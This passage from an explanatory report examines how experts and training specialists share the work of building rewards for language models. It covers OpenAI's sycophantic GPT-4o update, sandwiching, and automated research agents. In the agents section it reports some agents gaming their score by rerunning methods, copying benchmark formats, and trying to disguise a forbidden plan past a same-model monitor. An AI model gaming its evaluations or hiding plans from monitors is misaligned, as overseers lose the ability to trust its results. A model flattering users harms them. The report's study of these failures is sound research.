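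An older study, *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022), found much worse relations between developers and experts. It drew on interviews with 68 developers building AI for places with few resources, where experts such as farmers and radiologists helped collect the data. The developers treated the experts mainly as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

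Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this *deskilling*. It means giving skilled people work that uses very little of their skill, then judging them on how obediently they do it. It can also hide the cause of bad data. If a radiologist keeps departing from the labelling instructions, she may be careless, or the instructions may not fit what she sees in the scans. A developer who assumes she is careless will tighten supervision and leave the faulty instructions in place.

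The interviews covered only the developers' side and took place before chatbots became a common tool, so they don't show how contractors who write rubrics feel about their work today. Writing a rubric also draws on far more professional judgment than labelling data does. But *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define experts, points out that even specialists can be in an extractive relationship when a project's main goal is performance. High pay doesn't rule this out, since a well-paid physician can still have no influence over how the developer uses her rubric.

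The chatbot team seems to have respected its experts, and there was no sign of the hostility that Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found. But the simulator reduced a consultation to typing replies to repetitive prompts. Deskilling can therefore result from the design of a task as well as from a developer's low opinion of the experts.

### Who may stop a release?

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose measurements looked good but which made experienced testers uneasy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

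The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback may have made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations and tested the update on a small number of users, with generally good results from both. Its in-house testers also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

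OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It later said that launching was "the wrong call".

The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, but they were not clinicians or other outside experts. The case is therefore evidence of what can happen to an informed human judgment that no measurement supports, not of whether a psychiatrist would have caught the problem. A psychiatrist might have been able to identify a specific fault, such as the model encouraging someone to act on a delusion, which would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling.

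Still, there was some reason to hesitate before acting on a feeling. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common in development, a release involves perhaps hundreds of signals, and relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty and 18 sound, so only about 31% of their warnings would be correct. That wouldn't justify cancelling every update they disliked, but it is about three times the usual rate of faults, which would justify a delay of a few days to find out what had bothered them.

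Good test results should reduce this concern only if the tests could have revealed the fault. The automatic evaluations didn't test for sycophancy. The trial with users was misleading on this point because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the company had just added to the reward. If training had made the model better at pleasing people, users would have rated it well in the trial.

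Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, citing the lack of a sycophancy test. Better tests would have helped but wouldn't have settled who should decide when a tester and a test disagree. In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision, but doesn't name the role responsible or explain how it weighed the testers' concerns.

Previously, OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The company said it would now consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or faults in reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

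OpenAI made these promises within a week of the rollback. By October, it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, so it had applied at least part of the lesson to its release process. But a rule that a serious concern can block a launch is weaker than a rule about who may block it. If the people who want to launch also decide which concerns are serious, testers may be no more able to stop a launch than they were in April.

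### Making the handover work better

The workshops suggest that a simple improvement would be to let experts test criteria as they write them. A specialist could load ten answers that the physician has already graded and show the judge's grades beside hers. Each time she reworded a criterion, the judge would regrade the answers. The specialist would need to set aside other graded answers for testing, because a criterion that works on all ten can still fail on others.

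Some evidence suggests that experts like working this way. *LLARS* (2026) describes a shared workspace where experts and developers write prompts, generate answers and evaluate them together. In interviews with six experts and three developers, the experts said trying prompts directly on a model gave them a feel for how to word a task. Both groups said the workspace let them work together instead of passing documents back and forth. But the interviews came from the project that built the tool, and they were about convenience rather than whether the resulting models were better.

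The two groups also need to review failures together. The teaching consultants began to understand the automatic judge properly when they saw sample scores with explanations, and one of IBM's data scientists explained his model through a case that the other team already cared about. For a medical model, the specialist and the physician could go through a few bad answers each week and record the judge's verdict, the physician's verdict, the reason for any difference and what they changed. The same IBM data scientist started a shared document after people kept asking the same questions over two or three meetings. A record of failures would save time in the same way, and a physician who joined later could see why a criterion was worded oddly.

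Everyone should know in advance who decides when the two sides still disagree. A team could let any expert or tester pause a release for a few days by describing a worrying answer, and leave the final decision to one named person. That person should have to explain in writing why a concern was or wasn't serious enough to stop the release, and ideally wouldn't be mainly responsible for launching on time. Nobody has tested this arrangement in the cases described here, but it would have given OpenAI's testers a way to have an uneasy feeling investigated.

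Experts should also return regularly to rate conversations, even if developers do most of the rating. If the developers of the teaching chatbot had rated 100 conversations, the consultants could have rated 20 of them without seeing the developers' scores. Any pattern in the differences would have shown where the developers' idea of expert judgment was wrong. To reduce fatigue, experts could work in short sessions and speak their comments instead of typing them. The specialist should choose the conversations, so that experts tired of routine questions don't leave those out.

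Experts need to know what they are agreeing to. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether a team will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that limit use to a specific organisation or purpose, and rewards beyond hourly pay, such as authorship, acknowledgement or shared rights to the system's future outputs. Public credit may be difficult for contractors who have signed non-disclosure agreements, but a supplier could still allow a physician to say she had worked on a medical model.

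The team has to settle these terms before training starts. If the developers have already used a consultant's replies as the pattern for 1,000 synthetic dialogues, they may be unable to tell which dialogues draw on her advice, and deleting her original file won't remove her advice from the model.

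## Could one group, or an AI system, do both jobs?

When two groups share the work, one must hand over to the other, and that handover can fail. Some proposals remove it by giving experts the tools to build the reward themselves, keeping experts out of training until the final test, or giving parts of either job to AI systems. But there are also good reasons to keep the work split between two groups.

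### Two people who catch different mistakes

The best argument for the split is that finding different mistakes requires different knowledge. An engineer would probably approve an answer that recommended all 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, and a physician would probably approve a logarithmic confidence reward without seeing that it rewards wrong answers. Someone trained in both fields could catch both mistakes, but such people are scarce, and they would be checking their own work. A physician who forgot to put length in her rubric won't discover that by rereading the rubric, but a training specialist who sees the answers tripling in length has a reason to ask her about it.

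The split protects a model only while both people stay involved, and the teaching chatbot's developers gradually took over the experts' part.

### Experts who build the reward themselves

If experts wrote the prompts and criteria, graded the answers and adjusted the reward, nobody would have to translate their judgments. The rubric authors at Surge AI came close to this, because they also tuned the tasks' difficulty and tested the judge.

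Software could take over more of the specialist's work. Once the physician has ranked some answers, a program can calculate which weights reproduce her rankings and warn her if none do. It can also score a sample of the policy's answers and report how many groups tie. She would not need to understand GRPO, but she would need to know how to respond to a warning. Ties can mean that a task is too easy or too hard, or that the criteria are too coarse, and each problem needs a different fix.

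More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote an invalid reward despite some background in reinforcement learning, which is a reason for caution. But those participants had to come up with the numbers for the reward. A physician using a tool that required only rankings would not have to do that, and might do better than they did.

Scale is a harder problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research. They decided against asking researchers for the tasks because they thought this would be difficult to scale and that it could be hard to settle in advance how to grade each task. Their main training set had 6,872 research goals. If each goal and its criteria took a researcher an hour to write, the set would take more than three years of full-time work.

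### Non-experts train, experts test

A more radical idea is to keep experts out of training. It dates from 2021, when GPT-3 seemed to have absorbed a good deal of medicine but did not reliably use it to give good advice. The proposal was to choose a task at which a model could outperform one group of people but not another, and have the less capable group train it. AI safety researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. For example, people who can't program might train a model to write code, or people who speak only English might train one to translate from French.

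Other models could help the non-experts by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers. The team could also divide a hard question among many people, train them to judge better, and have the model explain its answers in terms they understand. The experts would test the finished model but contribute no examples, criteria or ratings to its training. Ideally, they would compare it with a second copy that experts had trained in the usual way.

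Developers might train a model without using available experts because they won't always have experts to rely on. If a model becomes better than every physician at some part of medicine, no physician can supply the correct judgment, and everyone is in the non-experts' position. Developers will then need a training method that works without experts, and they can test whether a method works only while experts can still check the result.

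Critics object that people who can't evaluate an answer can't steer a model towards better ones, so training would favour whatever looks good to them. Similarly, a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what she wants but can't tell whether the contract secures it. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution, and an owner who also knows contract law will usually get a better contract. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers that a trained model argued for, which supports the objection.

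Defenders reply that few people had tried, so nobody knew how hard the problem was. Non-experts might match an expert if they had much more time, or if many of them worked on the same question. That depends on whether the question divides into parts that each person can judge. Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. A person can measure whether a material has zero electrical resistance at room temperature without knowing how to invent one that does, but medical advice is rarely so easy to check.

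In the warfarin case, non-experts with a search tool would probably catch answer A, because many public sources warn against combining ibuprofen with warfarin. They would be less likely to question advice to give up green vegetables, which sounds careful. The physician would find that mistake when she tested the model.

The team can't tell from a failed test which part of training to change. If the expert explains what went wrong and the non-experts correct it, her judgment becomes part of the training, and she needs new questions for the next test. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it no longer shows whether non-experts could have trained the model alone. The test also needs a standard that experts share. When competent physicians disagree about how to weigh a risk, there is no single expert judgment for non-experts to match.

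### Language models in the expert's place

Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also reserved experts for the final test, but they took expert knowledge from published papers. A language model read each paper and extracted a research goal, a 15-item rubric and a reference solution. A second model picked the best of up to three sets per paper and cut the rubric to ten items. One paper was about software that improves the instructions language models receive for using tools. One item in its rubric repeated the goal's requirement that the process be fully automatic. Another required a way to decide when to stop revising, which was not in the goal.

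The judge was a frozen copy of the original model. It was given the rubric and the policy wasn't, so judging a plan was easier than writing one. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. Plans became much longer in early experiments, so the team penalised any over 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted for each judgment, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

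| Quality compared | Judgments favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. That is impressive for automatic extraction, but it doesn't show what the rubrics left out, and the loss of feasibility suggests they left something out. During training, the judge's ratings of how economical the plans were rose, while those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. The experts' judgment of feasibility is consistent with the stronger model's ratings.

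The medical evidence is weaker because only language models evaluated the policy that the team trained on goals from medical papers. On machine-learning plans, a majority vote of the same three models had agreed only modestly with the experts, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The medical policy also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had probably learned what a thorough plan looks like in any field, which is useful but isn't medical expertise.

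Language models can also list a field's typical errors. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model compare failed solutions with correct ones and list the errors that had caused the failures. It listed about 250 errors each for software, mathematics and chemical engineering. A judge marked a new solution wrong if any listed error applied. Models trained on these judgments performed nearly as well as those trained with a checking function, with as few as a fifth of the known answers.

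This may work better than the model-written "pitfall" criteria that failed to help Gunjal and colleagues, because the errors come from real failures instead of a model's guesses. But someone still has to supply the correct answers, and a reply to the patient on warfarin has no answer key. Weir and colleagues also checked the error lists against correct answers, without asking experts to review the lists.

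In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe ARGO, a system they built to find a readable rubric for what a reward model has learned from people's preferences. A language model proposes rubrics, a judge uses each one to choose between two answers at a time, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that bring the judge's choices closest to the reward model's.

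Applying ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of people who knew OpenAI's policies for its models well, produced different rubrics. The users' rubric valued concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" appeared, and favoured a confident tone and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The policy experts' rubric penalised invented details and favoured a well-chosen question over a guess. If patients supplied the preferences for the warfarin model, the resulting reward model could, like the users' one, favour a confident recommendation over asking what else the patient takes.

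The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so their preferences may explain only part of the contrast. The rubrics are also approximate, and those for the ordinary users matched the reward model's choice of answer about 76% of the time. Still, a physician can read such a rubric and object to a line in it. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether deleting such a line would improve the trained policy.

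### AI agents in the specialist's place

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do a substantial part of the training specialist's work. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and hiding uncertainty. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time, with five working in parallel for up to 48 hours on each. Each agent read the research literature, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again.

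The score measured how far training had moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, and the program combined the results with a geometric mean, which favours balanced progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, rather than the 50% of an ordinary average, and a benchmark with no improvement brings the whole score to zero.

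The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a related experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced those scores, so the scores are less convincing than results on unseen tests.

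To provide a reference point, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure for each behaviour is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

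In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 new runs and chose their own in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. So the agents may not need a specialist to suggest a method, at least when good benchmarks already exist. Anthropic also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. That problem resembles sandwiching, with the weaker model in place of the non-experts.

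The agents' methods had side effects that the safeguards could miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten final methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. A specialist preparing a model for patients would want a larger test before accepting such drops.

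Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of them for rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten attempts, the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these became a final method. However, the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots.

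### How much of each job has been automated?

Researchers have automated parts of both jobs, but they have checked the results in very different ways.

| Task | Automated method | Result | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Extraction from papers | 84% of items necessary | Machine-learning experts |
| Listing typical errors | Comparison of failed and correct solutions | Up to 11.6% better at spotting wrong solutions | Known answers |
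| Grading research plans | Vote of three models | Agreement of 0.30 | Machine-learning experts |
| Setting stated confidence | Reward with a scoring rule | Calibration error cut from 0.37 to 0.03 | Known answers |
| Designing training methods | Teams of agents | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Benchmarks and automated audits |
| Detecting exploitation | Auditing agent | All six exploited runs flagged | Flaws the researchers had planted |
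| Choosing when to stop | Stronger judge | Training stopped at step 100, before the judges diverged | No separate check |

People still decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviours and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. This choice matters because methods the agents developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. For the warfarin model, a physician would have to decide what the benchmarks test, and the agents would optimise for whatever she chose.

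People also designed the procedures for questioning experts. Goel and colleagues chose which qualities to ask about, and their separate question on feasibility revealed the plans' main weakness, which the overall preference of 70% would not have shown.

The stronger judge in the last row is not always available either. Goel and colleagues could use a stronger model to check a mid-sized model's progress, but they point out that a developer training the most capable model would need human experts for those checks, because no stronger model would exist.
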